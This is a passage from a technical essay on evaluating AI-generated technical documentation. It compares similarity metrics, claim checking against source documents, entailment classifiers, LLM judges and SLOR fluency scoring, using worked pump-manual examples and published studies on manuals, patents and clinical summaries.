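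Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. A word's weight is −log of the share of references that contain it, so a word found in 10 of 1,000 references weighs 4.6 and a word found in all of them weighs 0. This would probably help with torque values, which vary from one procedure to the next, but it would make errors in the isolation step harder to detect. If every service procedure in the collection starts with "Isolate", that word has a weight of 0, although it is the instruction that protects the fitter.

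Embeddings don't solve the problem with numbers either. BERTScore gives credit for "imported" in place of "foreign" because their vectors are similar, and the vectors for "25" and "35" are likely to be similar too, since the numbers occur in similar sentences. If the cosine between the two torques' vectors were 0.9 and all the other words matched perfectly, Text B would score 0.995, which is even higher than its ROUGE-L.

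Such errors matter less when the aim is to rank systems by their average score over many texts. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 German-to-English translation systems and found that average BERTScores had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with human judgements, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. With only five systems, for Turkish into English, the correlations were 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.66 for BLEU. Similarity metrics also remain competitive in translation, where Lavie and colleagues found in 2025 that they led at scoring single segments, but translators have less freedom than technical writers.

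### Software documentation at Nokia

There is much less evidence for technical documentation. In *Generative AI for Technical Writing* (2025), de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen compared a technical writer's scores with several automatic ones. The texts came from an internal Nokia chatbot that looks up passages in the documentation for Network as Code and passes them to a language model. Network as Code lets programmers control network functions such as bandwidth from their own software.

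The researchers gave the chatbot 12 prompts. Some were direct questions, and others were requests for a whole documentation page based on a piece of code. Three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small Mistral 7B) answered each prompt at two temperatures, settings that control how much the wording varies, producing 72 responses.

One professional technical writer who knew the product marked the errors in each response using an adapted version of MQM. A response started at 1 and lost 0.25 for an error that caused no major confusion, 0.5 for a seriously misleading one, and 0.75 for one that could damage the company's image, such as ignoring a privacy reminder. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, scored every response from 0 to 1 against the product documentation. BLEU, ROUGE-L and simple token overlap measured each response's similarity to the same documentation.

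To compare the scores, de Souza and colleagues estimated a network in which each link between two measures has a weight. The method removes weak links. Weights in such a network are normally partial correlations, meaning that they describe how two measures vary together among responses that are alike on all the other measures. The technical writer's score had these links:

| Automatic measure | Weight with the writer's score |
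|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.27 |
| Token overlap, recall | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L, precision | 0.14 |
| BLEU | −0.33 |

The paper concludes that human evaluation is more closely related to the LLM judge than to the similarity metrics. This is true of the positive weights, but the largest weight in absolute value is BLEU's, which is negative. The paper suggests that this may be because BLEU penalizes short responses, which can still be good.

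BLEU, ROUGE-L and token overlap all count shared words and correlate strongly with one another, which affects how to interpret BLEU's negative weight of −0.33. If the weights are partial correlations, then among responses with similar ROUGE-L and token overlap, those with a higher BLEU tended to have lower ratings. BLEU on its own could still rise with quality.

The writer and the judge differed widely on a prompt that asked how to attach a device to a slice, a reserved part of a network, using Nokia's programming tools. The writer gave GPT-4's answer 1.0 because the code was complete and answered the question. The judge gave it 0.25 because the answer did not mention that the slice has to be active first. Yet the judge also described the answer as relevant and correct in its explanation, which earns 0.75 on the scale in its instructions. Across the whole set, nearly all of the judge's scores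 were 0.25 or 0.75, and none were 0.5.

The study is too small to rank the metrics. For an ordinary correlation of 0.27 across 72 independent texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.47, which includes the 0.20 for token overlap. The study's responses weren't independent, since each prompt had six. Because there was only one rater, we also don't know the highest correlation a metric could reach.

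The judge was also the same version of GPT-4 that had written 24 of the 72 responses, and it may have favoured its own style. We can't tell from the scores, because both the writer and the judge gave GPT-4 averages above 0.75, which could equally mean that its answers were the best. They disagreed more about Mistral, which averaged less than 0.50 from the writer but more than 0.60 from the judge. All the models date from 2023, and a current judge would probably follow its scale better. BLEU and ROUGE-L have not changed since then, so their results are less dated, although newer models make fewer of the gross errors that word overlap can detect.

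### Three studies of patents

Patents have received more attention, but the results conflict. In *PatentScore* (Yoo, Xu and Cao, 2025), experts rated the first claims of generated patents. In *Pat-DEVAL* (Yoo and Pan, 2026), experts rated generated descriptions, the long part of a patent that explains how the invention works. In Patent-CE, a benchmark for patent claims, experts compared generated claims in pairs.

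| Study | Texts | Expert judgement | Statistic | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | 400 claims, one generator | ratings from 1 to 5 | Pearson | BLEU −0.12, ROUGE-L −0.16 | BERTScore −0.16 |
| Yoo and Pan | 146 descriptions, one generator | ratings from 1 to 5 | Pearson | BLEU 0.07, ROUGE-L 0.09 | BERTScore 0.23 |
| Patent-CE | claims, several generators | pairwise comparison | Kendall | near 0.3 | lower than word overlap |

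Chance explains only part of the spread. With 146 texts, correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 are indistinguishable from zero. But the 95% intervals for BERTScore, roughly 0.07 to 0.38 for the descriptions and −0.26 to −0.06 for the claims, don't overlap. Kendall and Pearson values are not directly comparable, but converting them would widen the gap, since a Kendall correlation is usually closer to zero than a Pearson correlation for the same data. A Kendall value of 0.3 means that, ties aside, the metric orders 65% of pairs as the experts do, compared with 50% expected by chance.

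The three experts in PatentScore correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.85, so disagreement among them does not explain the low values, and a good metric could have scored much higher.

The format of the judgements probably matters most. In a pairwise comparison of two drafts for the same invention, both drafts have the same reference. With separate ratings, the metric also has to compare drafts across inventions, and some inventions are simply easier to match. A short claim for a familiar device leaves little choice of words, while a complicated one can take many forms. Take two invented inventions with two drafts each:

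| Invention | Draft | Similarity | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bracket | 1 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Simple bracket | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Control system | 1 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Control system | 2 | 0.20 | 4 |

Within each invention, the metric scores the better draft higher, but across all four drafts its Pearson correlation with the ratings is −0.71. Negative correlations like those in PatentScore can therefore arise even if the metric is useful for choosing between two drafts of the same claim. Whether this happened in PatentScore is unknown, but anyone with the data could check by having several drafts of each claim rated.

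The number of generators also affects the correlation. When weak and strong models both contribute, some drafts are badly wrong and share few words with the reference, so a metric can more easily separate them from the good ones. Drafts from a single model vary less. If a metric correlates with ratings at 0.50 over a wide range of quality, halving that range lowers the correlation to about 0.28. A narrower range can shrink a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative. It also can't fully explain the results in PatentScore. The paper's own LLM-based score reached 0.82 on the same claims, so the claims did differ in quality in ways a metric could detect.

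Word-matching metrics may have done better than embeddings in Patent-CE and worse in Pat-DEVAL because patent claims are more formulaic than descriptions. A claim is a single sentence with set phrases, and it should use the same term for the same part throughout. If a draft changes "lever" to "handle", exact matching detects the change, while embeddings treat the two words as close. A description has thousands of words and many acceptable forms, which Yoo and Pan call a "one-to-many" mapping, so exact matches are mostly luck and recognising paraphrases helps. BERTScore did best on their rating of technical content, at 0.31, and worst on legal compliance, at 0.15. If they ran the software without splitting the descriptions, these figures reflect only the first page or so of each text.

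PatentScore and Patent-CE both deal with claims, however, so genre can't explain why they disagree. Even in text this formulaic, word overlap doesn't measure how much a substitution changes the meaning. In an example from PatentScore, the human claim covers a method of "receiving sensor data; extracting features; and authenticating a user". The generated claim replaces "receiving" with "obtaining", which changes little, and "extracting" with "processing", which removes the information about where the features come from. ROUGE-L deducts one word for each substitution. The whole generated claim has a ROUGE-L of 0.60 and received an average rating of 3.33 out of 5.

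The references may also be flawed. They are claims that applicants filed, and filed claims are not necessarily well drafted. If a generated claim improves on the original, the improvement lowers its similarity score. There is some evidence that generated text can be better, since the experts in Zuo and colleagues' study sometimes preferred generated abstracts to human-written ones.

### Where similarity still helps

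Similarity metrics are fast, repeatable and cost little to run, and they work well for flagging text that may need review. One use is to detect regressions, where a change to the model, the prompt or the document database makes the output worse. A team can keep a fixed set of tasks with approved texts, regenerate all the drafts after each change, and compare each new score with the old score for the same task. Each task then serves as its own baseline, which avoids the problem with easy and hard inventions. If the score for the pump instruction drops from 0.95 to 0.45, someone should read the new draft to judge whether it is actually worse, because the cause may be a harmless rewording such as Text A.

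For this purpose, the matching is often more useful than the score. ROUGE-L lines up the two texts to calculate its score, so software can also display the unmatched words. For Text B, these are "25" in the reference and "35" in the draft. A reviewer would probably approve the draft if shown only its score of 0.95, but not if shown the two numbers side by side. The display helps little with Text A, because more than half the reference's words are unmatched.

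Measuring overlap with the source instead of a reference also reveals copying. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, measured the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source article. On 100 news articles, it was about 0.97 for the summarisation model BART, which mostly copied, and about 0.7 for Pegasus, which reworded more. In patents, the same check can find abstracts that repeat a claim word for word, one of the faults in Zuo and colleagues' list. When copying is required, as when a manual has to reproduce a prescribed safety warning unchanged, an exact match is the right test.

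Katwe and colleagues go further and treat low overlap as a sign of possible hallucination. They compare the share of new words in a summary with the share in a human-written one, and mark the summary as high-risk if its share is much higher. In one set of 50 articles, this marked 22 of the Pegasus summaries as high-risk. But new words do not necessarily introduce unsupported statements. A careful paraphrase has many new words and no new facts, whereas the only new word in Text B is an important one. The measure can help decide which drafts to read first, but a draft with a low risk score still needs checking.

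Finally, similarity metrics can catch gross failures, such as an empty file, the wrong language, a draft that stops halfway or instructions for a different machine. An unrelated instruction, "Store the spare filters in a dry place and record the date of delivery in the log", has a ROUGE-L of 0.21 with the pump reference, all of it from words like "the" and "in". Text A, a sound paraphrase, scores 0.45, so a threshold between the two scores would keep it and reject the unrelated instruction. BLEU can't do this for single short passages, because it gives both texts zero. The right threshold depends on the length and type of document. A team can set it by scoring a few hundred deliberately mismatched pairs from its own files, much as Zhang and colleagues did to find their baseline.

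## Checking claims against the source documents

Claim checking compares each statement in a draft with the source document. It immediately flags the 35 Nm in Text B, but should not lower the score of a sound paraphrase such as Text A.

The newest models still make such errors. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates of 6.5–19.2% when summarising a supplied document.

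### From draft to score

Claim checking has five steps:

1. Split the draft into claims, each a single checkable statement. Text B yields five: isolate the pump, tighten four M8 bolts, tighten them to 35 Nm, use a cross pattern, and recheck the torque after 24 hours.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Check the torque again after 24 hours" becomes "Check the torque of the pump's four M8 bolts again 24 hours after tightening them".
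3. Find the passages in the source that bear on the claim.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it. The service sheet supports four of Text B's claims and contradicts the fifth.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The last step usually produces the two shares already worked out for the pump drafts:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the draft

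coverage = required facts present in the draft / all required facts

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, describe faithfulness as the standard claim-level measure. A team that measured only faithfulness would give Text C 4/4 and miss the omitted isolation step, which lowers its coverage to 4/5.

A vague draft can also pass a check against its source. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report and is told only that it is clean "but it has some challenges too", an answer the report fully supports.

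To measure coverage, the checker works in the other direction, looking for each required fact in the draft. Someone first has to list the required facts, which is feasible for a pump instruction but not for a long specification. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, had no such list for 20 electronic component datasheets totalling 1,040 pages. They had GPT-5.4 extract the specifications twice, once piece by piece and once from the whole datasheet in a single request, and measured how much of each result the other contained. The piecewise version fully covered 83.6% of the single-request version, which covered only 10.5% of the piecewise one. Comparing two extractions shows what one of them missed, but it can't detect a fact missing from both.

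### Where splitting goes wrong

Manuals pose a problem at the first step because an instruction is neither true nor false. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against patients' records, and classed commands, questions and fragments as invalid because they can't be verified. When they split human-written summaries at sentence boundaries, 19.8% of the pieces were invalid, compared with 0.4% when a language model rewrote the summaries as simple claims.

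"Isolate the pump" therefore has to be rewritten as a statement about the procedure, such as "The procedure requires the fitter to isolate the pump before working on the bolts". The claims have to include the order of the steps. Otherwise, the draft that moved isolation to the end, which had the highest BLEU and chrF scores, would score 5/5 for faithfulness because it contains all five facts.

The score also depends on how finely you split the text into claims. One of Text B's three sentences is wrong, so scoring by sentence gives a faithfulness of 0.67. Splitting the text into the five facts raises the score to 0.80, and counting "four bolts" and "M8 bolts" separately raises it to 0.83. Chung and colleagues obtained 9,108 simple claims but only 4,182 sentences from the same summaries. Faithfulness scores from two tools are comparable only if both split texts the same way.

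The share of supported claims also obscures single errors in long documents. A manual with 200 claims and one wrong torque value has a faithfulness of 0.995. A useful report therefore lists each unsupported claim and its severity beside the score.

A language model that rewrites claims can introduce errors or remove them. Qiao and Dick observed that models sometimes alter information when they repeat it, so their system lets the model issue only instructions such as "merge" or "rename", which an ordinary program then carries out on the stored text. Removing an error is just as harmful in checking. If the splitter changed a mistaken 35 Nm to the more usual 25 Nm, the error would disappear before the claim was compared with the source. A simple safeguard is to confirm that every number in the claims also occurs in the draft.

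### Deciding whether the source supports a claim

Researchers have built several kinds of program for the fourth step.

*Entailment classifiers* take a premise (the source passage) and a hypothesis (the claim), and estimate the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They are small and fast, but they are trained mostly on pairs of short sentences, so a checker built on one has to split a long source into passages and combine the results.

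*Question-answering methods* are now mainly of historical interest. QuestEval, from 2021, generates questions from the texts and compares the answers found in each. For Text B, a question about the torque would get "35 Nm" from the draft and "25 Nm" from the sheet. This only works if the program asks the right question. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully when people corrected the errors in a summary.

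*Small trained checkers* learn the task directly. MiniCheck trains a modest language model on artificially generated examples of supported and unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson note that the model matched GPT-4 on this task in 2024. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, later performed best.

*LLM judges* can read long sources and explain their verdicts, but their performance depends heavily on the model. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 48.5 on a set of news summaries, and the 405-billion-parameter version scored 77.7.

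In 2026, several companies released hybrid models that Hobbs and Hinson call decision models. These answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. Decision models held the top five places on the main public leaderboard when Hobbs and Hinson tested their own system.

### How accurate the checkers are

That leaderboard is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. It tests whether a supplied document logically supports a statement (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). The test portion has 29,320 claims from news summaries, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia and answers to questions. None of the sets consists of manuals or patents.

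The measure is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

BAcc = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

Here, TP and FN are the numbers of supported claims that the checker accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of unsupported claims that it rejects and accepts. The formula averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so a checker can't score well on unbalanced data just by always giving the more common answer. In the largest of the 11 sets, 92% of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepts everything is right 92% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

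| Checker | Average of 11 sets | News articles with multi-sentence summaries | Answers to experts' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general model (2025) | 77.6 | 69.1 | 60.2 |
| Clef, decision model (2026) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| nimble-v4-max, decision model (2026) | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore, three models combined (2026) | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 |

The averages rose by only about two points in a year, while models improved greatly at most other tasks. Hobbs and Hinson's 95% interval for their own system is also about two points wide, so the ranking among the leading systems is unreliable. Every leading system scores near 60 on the answers to experts' questions, the material closest to specialist writing, and guessing would score 50. Some of the shortfall probably comes from inconsistent human labels.

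A checker with an average near 80 can still raise mostly false alarms on a document with few errors. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the 11 sets. If it had the same rates on a manual with 200 claims, two of them unsupported, it would probably catch one or both errors, but it would also flag about 36 of the 198 supported claims, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real.

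The same rates distort the score. The checker would accept about 81% of the claims in this manual, although the true faithfulness is 99%. If k is the share of supported claims that a checker keeps and c the share of unsupported claims that it catches, a better estimate is

faithfulness = (accepted share − (1 − c)) / (k + c − 1)

This gives (0.813 − 0.228) / 0.591, or 0.99. The correction works only if k and c come from similar documents, and it cannot identify which claims are wrong.

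FACTS Grounding uses longer source documents and scores each response as a whole. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 860 public and 859 private examples. The documents cover subjects such as finance, medicine and law, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. A response counts as accurate only if every claim that needs support has it, so Text B would fail. The second version, from December 2025, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and also fails responses that don't properly answer the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%.

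The judges' own accuracy limits how much these scores mean. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 320 responses and selected them by macro-F1, which averages the balance of precision and recall over the grounded and the ungrounded responses. Both judges scored about 65. The published rates allow a reader to reconstruct the counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly rejected, of 252 |
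|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught two-thirds, but most of the responses it flagged were grounded. Accepting all 320 responses as grounded would have been correct 79% of the time, more often than either judge. These models are more than a year old and newer judges may well do better, but the benchmark's published scores are based on these two.

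### An entailment score for 1,800 clinical-trial summaries

Public benchmarks rarely include long technical records. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) applied an entailment classifier to such records and found that its scores gave little information about unsupported claims.

The study used 200 completed trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov: 146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one each for doctors, patients and insurers, giving 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. A small classifier, DeBERTa-v3-small, took the trial record as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. The main score was the average probability of entailment.

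The averages were 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. Williams concludes that the record only weakly supports most of the sentences. One annotator also rated 51 of the summaries on six qualities, using a scale from 1 to 3 where 3 is fully faithful. Unsupported claims received the worst average, 1.55, while factual accuracy averaged 2.29.

Across the 51 summaries, the entailment score had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the combined ratings (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53). Its correlation with the rating for unsupported claims was −0.06 (interval about −0.33 to 0.22). With so few summaries, a modest relation remains possible, but the score can't replace a reader who looks for unsupported claims.

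Williams attributes the failure to the nature of entailment, because a plausible invention that doesn't contradict the record may still score normally. But a working classifier should label such a claim as neither entailed nor contradicted and give it a low entailment probability. More strikingly, almost everything scored low, which leaves little room to separate good sentences from bad.

The length of the records could explain this. Classifiers of this family usually read about 512 tokens, and a trial's posted results can be far longer because they include figures for every treatment group and time point. Williams does not report how long the records were or whether the software truncated them. Williams lists the outcome results last among the record's seven fields. If the premise followed that order, truncation would have removed the results first, and even an accurate sentence about them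 would have had no support in the remaining text. Sentences that combine several facts would also score low, even without truncation.

Anyone with the data could test this by counting tokens, dividing long records into passages and keeping the highest entailment score for each claim. Even newer classifiers need this precaution. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) worked with legal, medical and other documents of 2 to 50 pages. Many exceeded the 8,192-token limit of the classifier type they first considered. They trained a language model with a 32,768-token limit instead, and still had to shorten some documents.

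Williams then gave the summarising models related research abstracts as background. The average entailment probability rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Since the score did not follow the annotator's ratings of unsupported claims, the increase is not evidence that the summaries contained fewer such claims.

### VeriFact and the clinicians

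VeriFact, Chung and colleagues' system, avoids the length problem by searching the source. It splits a patient's record into facts, stores them in a database and looks up the most relevant ones for each claim. The search uses both shared words and similar embeddings, and a second model reorders the results. A judge based on Llama 3.1 70B receives the selected facts with their dates and authors, and labels the claim supported, not supported or not addressed.

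In one example, a generated summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient "due to worsening septic shock", but according to the nursing notes, they had done so for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the claim as not supported. Separate searches for "intubated" and "septic shock" would have found support for both halves of the claim, but the error was in the causal link between them.

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues collected 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by a language model. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each statement, and the pool worked 1,618 hours in total. Majority votes and a review of the remaining disputes produced the final labels. VeriFact agreed with these labels in up to 92.7% of cases, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign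 that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

VeriFact's figure measures agreement with a consensus, which removes much of the random error, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement with one another and so includes both clinicians' mistakes. If each clinician matches the true label with probability p and errs independently, two clinicians choosing between two labels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.885 when p is about 0.94. By that estimate, an average clinician would match the true labels slightly more often than VeriFact did. A fair test would compare each clinician with a consensus of the others.

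Agreement was also lowest, at 31–34%, on the statements that matter most, those that at least one clinician marked "not supported". When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%, so the clinicians were seldom unanimous that a statement lacked support. High overall agreement came mostly from the many statements that were obviously right, so a checker can reach high overall agreement without being good at finding errors.

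The source can also be incomplete. Clinicians agreed on 88.5% of simple claims from generated summaries but only 73.3% of those from human-written ones. The doctors who wrote the human-written summaries had talked with patients and read notes from other wards, and the database included neither the conversations nor those notes. Similarly, a manual might include a true fact from a fitter's own notes that is missing from the service sheet.

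### Numbers, conditions, tables and conflicting sources

Technical documents contain material that the public benchmarks hardly test.

**Numbers and units.** A program that compares numbers exactly can catch an error like 35 Nm, but it can also reject correct claims. Hobbs and Hinson included such a rule, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching only 29 unsupported ones. This may be because the same value can be written in different ways. In the pump drafts, Text A says "one day" where the sheet says 24 hours, and an American edition could correctly give 18.4 pound-feet for 25 Nm. The program has to convert units and number words before comparing values, and a mismatch should prompt a closer look instead of an automatic rejection.

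If the service sheet specified 25 Nm for dry threads and less for oiled ones, a draft that said only "Tighten to 25 Nm" would match a number in the source but mislead a fitter with oiled bolts. Splitting the draft into individual claims makes this worse if it separates the torque from its condition. Qiao and Dick count a specification as fully covered only if the value, unit, product variant and operating conditions are all recoverable, and the same rule suits claims. One datasheet in their collection uses the symbol V<sub>DD</sub> for both the normal supply voltage and the absolute maximum. A draft that confused the two would be wrong even though its number and symbol both appear in the datasheet.

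**Tables and figures.** A table cell can't be interpreted without its row, its column heading and often a footnote, so Qiao and Dick keep each table whole, however long it is. They leave out figures, as do many systems that convert PDFs to text. A checker that is given only the text will label a correct dimension from a drawing as unsupported, so claims that rest on figures need to be checked separately by a person or a model that reads images.

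Some claims can be checked only by combining passages. The claim that a sensor's main supply is 1.71–3.6 V may rest on two statements, one identifying V<sub>DD</sub> as the main supply pin and another giving the voltage range for V<sub>DD</sub>. A checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time would find that neither supports it, so it must be given both together. Checking a statement such as "No other bolts need rechecking" requires a search of the whole document.

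How much of the source the judge is given also affects comparisons between systems. Qiao and Dick report that 98.8% of the specifications from their piecewise method were faithful, compared with 76.1% from the single request. But they checked the piecewise specifications against the whole passage they came from, and the single-request ones against a short quotation that the model had to reproduce exactly. Some of the difference may come from inexact quotations of correct facts.

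A checker that keeps only the best match will accept a claim if one passage supports it, even if a newer revision contradicts it. VeriFact includes dates and authors that the judge can consider, but in a technical department someone still has to decide which document takes precedence. When sources conflict, the checker should therefore report both passages.

An LLM judge may also draw on its own knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini encyclopedia articles altered to contain false statements, along with a faithful summary that repeated the false statement and an unfaithful one that stated the real fact. The model scored the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. Technical sources often depart from general knowledge for good reason. If the sheet specified an unusually low torque to protect a soft housing, such a judge might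 accept a draft that gave the customary value.

### Do checkers respond to meaning or to surface cues?

Ramprasad and Wallace raise the broader objection that checkers may agree with people because faithful texts tend to look different from unfaithful ones. For example, a faithful summary often shares more words with its source, and a program could learn this without comparing any facts.

Their first test used a simple classifier that saw only surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier judged it correctly with high confidence, and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. Every checker did worse on the hard summaries, including MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because incorrect human labels will be disproportionately common among summaries that a reasonable classifier gets confidently wrong, and even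 a perfect checker would be marked wrong on those.

Their experiments with edited summaries are more persuasive. They compared correcting errors with making edits that didn't change the facts. Adding the empty phrase "the document discusses" raised most specialised checkers' scores by 0.10–0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did. In one example, chosen because the change was large, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. MiniCheck also tended to give a lower score when a sentence was reworded with a negation but kept its meaning. This is a concern for safety instructions, where "Do not open the pump until it is isolated" should score the same as "Isolate the pump before opening it". The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores were much more stable.

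Most checkers also gave a faulty summary a higher score when the researchers added a correct sentence from the source. This result has a simpler explanation, since any score based on the share of supported claims should rise when correct claims are added. If Text B gained five more correct facts, its faithfulness would rise from 4/5 to 9/10 even though the wrong torque remained. Checking claims one by one removes both weaknesses, because an empty phrase contains no claim and added facts don't change the verdict on 35 Nm.

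The 2026 checkers have not been tested on the same edits, but Hobbs and Hinson's results offer indirect evidence. In the set of news articles with multi-sentence summaries, an unsupported summary is typically right except for one detail, much like Text B. Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models caught 37% and 33% of these summaries, compared with about 66% of unsupported claims across all sets. GauntletScore, which checks such summaries sentence by sentence, caught 58% (33 of 57). The newer models therefore still tended to pass a text when most of it matched the source.

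Checkers also still reject claims that the source supports. On one-sentence news summaries with heavy paraphrasing, GauntletScore kept only 65% of the supported claims. AI agents reviewed a sample of its mistakes on Wikipedia claims and judged that it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail. Reliance on surface similarity would explain both patterns, but so could long texts and strict decision rules.

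A technical team can test a checker on its own documents. The team makes two versions of an approved text, one with a single number, unit or condition changed and the other reworded without changing any facts. Only the factual change should lower the score. The checker fails if it scores the version with the error above the reworded one.

### Combining several checkers

If checkers make different mistakes, combining them should help. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) fitted a model based on decision trees to human ratings, using measures of word overlap, embedding similarity and graph structure along with an LLM judge's scores. The combined score correlated more closely with the ratings than the individual metrics did in every domain they tested.

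The evidence has limits for technical text. The domains were general questions and conversations, all the responses came from one small model, and each domain had only about 100 rated examples. With so few examples, a flexible model can fit noise in the data. The LLM judge alone was already strong on short answers, with a correlation of 0.815.

GauntletScore combines several complete checkers. Two decision models read every claim, and a general frontier model also reads it unless both find support for it with high confidence. The system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, keep the code and the models' identities secret but have published its verdict on every claim.

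Over the full test, the combination scored 1.7 and 2.2 points higher than the two decision models did alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 0.4 points higher than the frontier model alone, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.4. It kept more of the supported claims than the frontier model did (82.5% vs. 79.7%) but caught fewer of the unsupported ones (77.5% vs. 79.5%). Requiring two models to agree reduces false alarms but misses more errors, which makes it the wrong choice for checking a torque value or an isolation step.

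On that sample, the three models had balanced accuracies of 78.7, 77.8 and 79.6, and combining them gave 80.0. If three checkers with an accuracy of about 79% made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 88% of the time. The small gain therefore implies that the models mostly fail on the same claims. All three would get ambiguous or wrongly labelled claims wrong, and adding a fourth model would not help with those.

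Combining checkers can also save money. Hobbs and Hinson cite a system of ten small open models that came within about 2.9 points of a frontier judge for roughly one sixty-fourth of the price. In their own test, the two cheaper models both labelled 5,911 claims, a fifth of the total, as supported with high confidence, and about 98.7% of those labels were correct. The other 74 claims were wrongly accepted without the third model checking them.

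## Finding errors of language and terminology

A draft can agree with its source on every point and still contain mistakes. If Text A said "M8 blots" instead of "M8 bolts", a claim checker would probably pass it. It would also pass a manual that calls the same part a gland nut on one page and a packing nut on another, because the source supports each statement on its own. A fitter will understand the misspelling, but may take the two names to mean two different parts and look for a second nut.

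### Fluency from probabilities

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sentence, usually expressed as a logarithm. Garbled sentences are less probable than natural ones, so this logarithm can serve as a fluency score without a reference text or human ratings. Each extra word lowers it, so it has to be divided by the number of words.

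The average still penalises rare words, and technical text has many of them. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) gives the example of "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Both are equally fluent, but a model will probably score the second lower because "Tuvalu" is rarer.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for this by subtracting what the words would score on their frequency alone:

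SLOR = (ln p(sentence) − sum of ln p(word)) / number of words

Here, p(sentence) comes from the language model, and p(word) is how often the word occurs in the training text, whatever the context. Take two ten-word instructions, with invented figures:

| Sentence | Log-probability | Average per word | Word-frequency term | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the gasket before you tighten the four gland bolts | −40 | −4 | −85 | (−40 + 85) / 10 = 4.5 |
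| Fit the cover before you tighten the four long bolts | −30 | −3 | −75 | (−30 + 75) / 10 = 4.5 |

The plain average ranks the first sentence lower only because "gasket" and "gland" are rare, whereas SLOR gives both sentences the same score. A SLOR value of 4.5 means that the context makes a typical word about 90 times (e^4.5) as likely as it would be from its overall frequency alone.

A misspelling breaks this pattern. Suppose the context makes "bolts" 20,000 times more likely than usual but "blots" no more likely. Writing "blots" at the end of the first sentence would lower its SLOR from 4.5 to about 3.5. In a 40-word sentence, the same misspelling would lower it by only 0.25, so looking for single words with a low value works better than relying on the average. Neither method detects the wrong torque, because "35" fits the sentence as well as "25" does.

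Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 shortened texts from four systems, which people had rated for fluency from 1 to 3. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the plain average and 0.43 for ROUGE-L with several references. Within the output of any one system, where quality varied less, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.36. This weaker correlation is a reason for caution when using SLOR today. A language model builds its drafts from words to which it assigns high probability, and another model will usually assign them high probability too, so SLOR is probably more useful for finding isolated slips than for ranking drafts.

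### Rules for terms, abbreviations and references

Simple programs with fixed rules can detect sentences that are each correct but don't fit together, but SLOR can't because it scores one sentence at a time.

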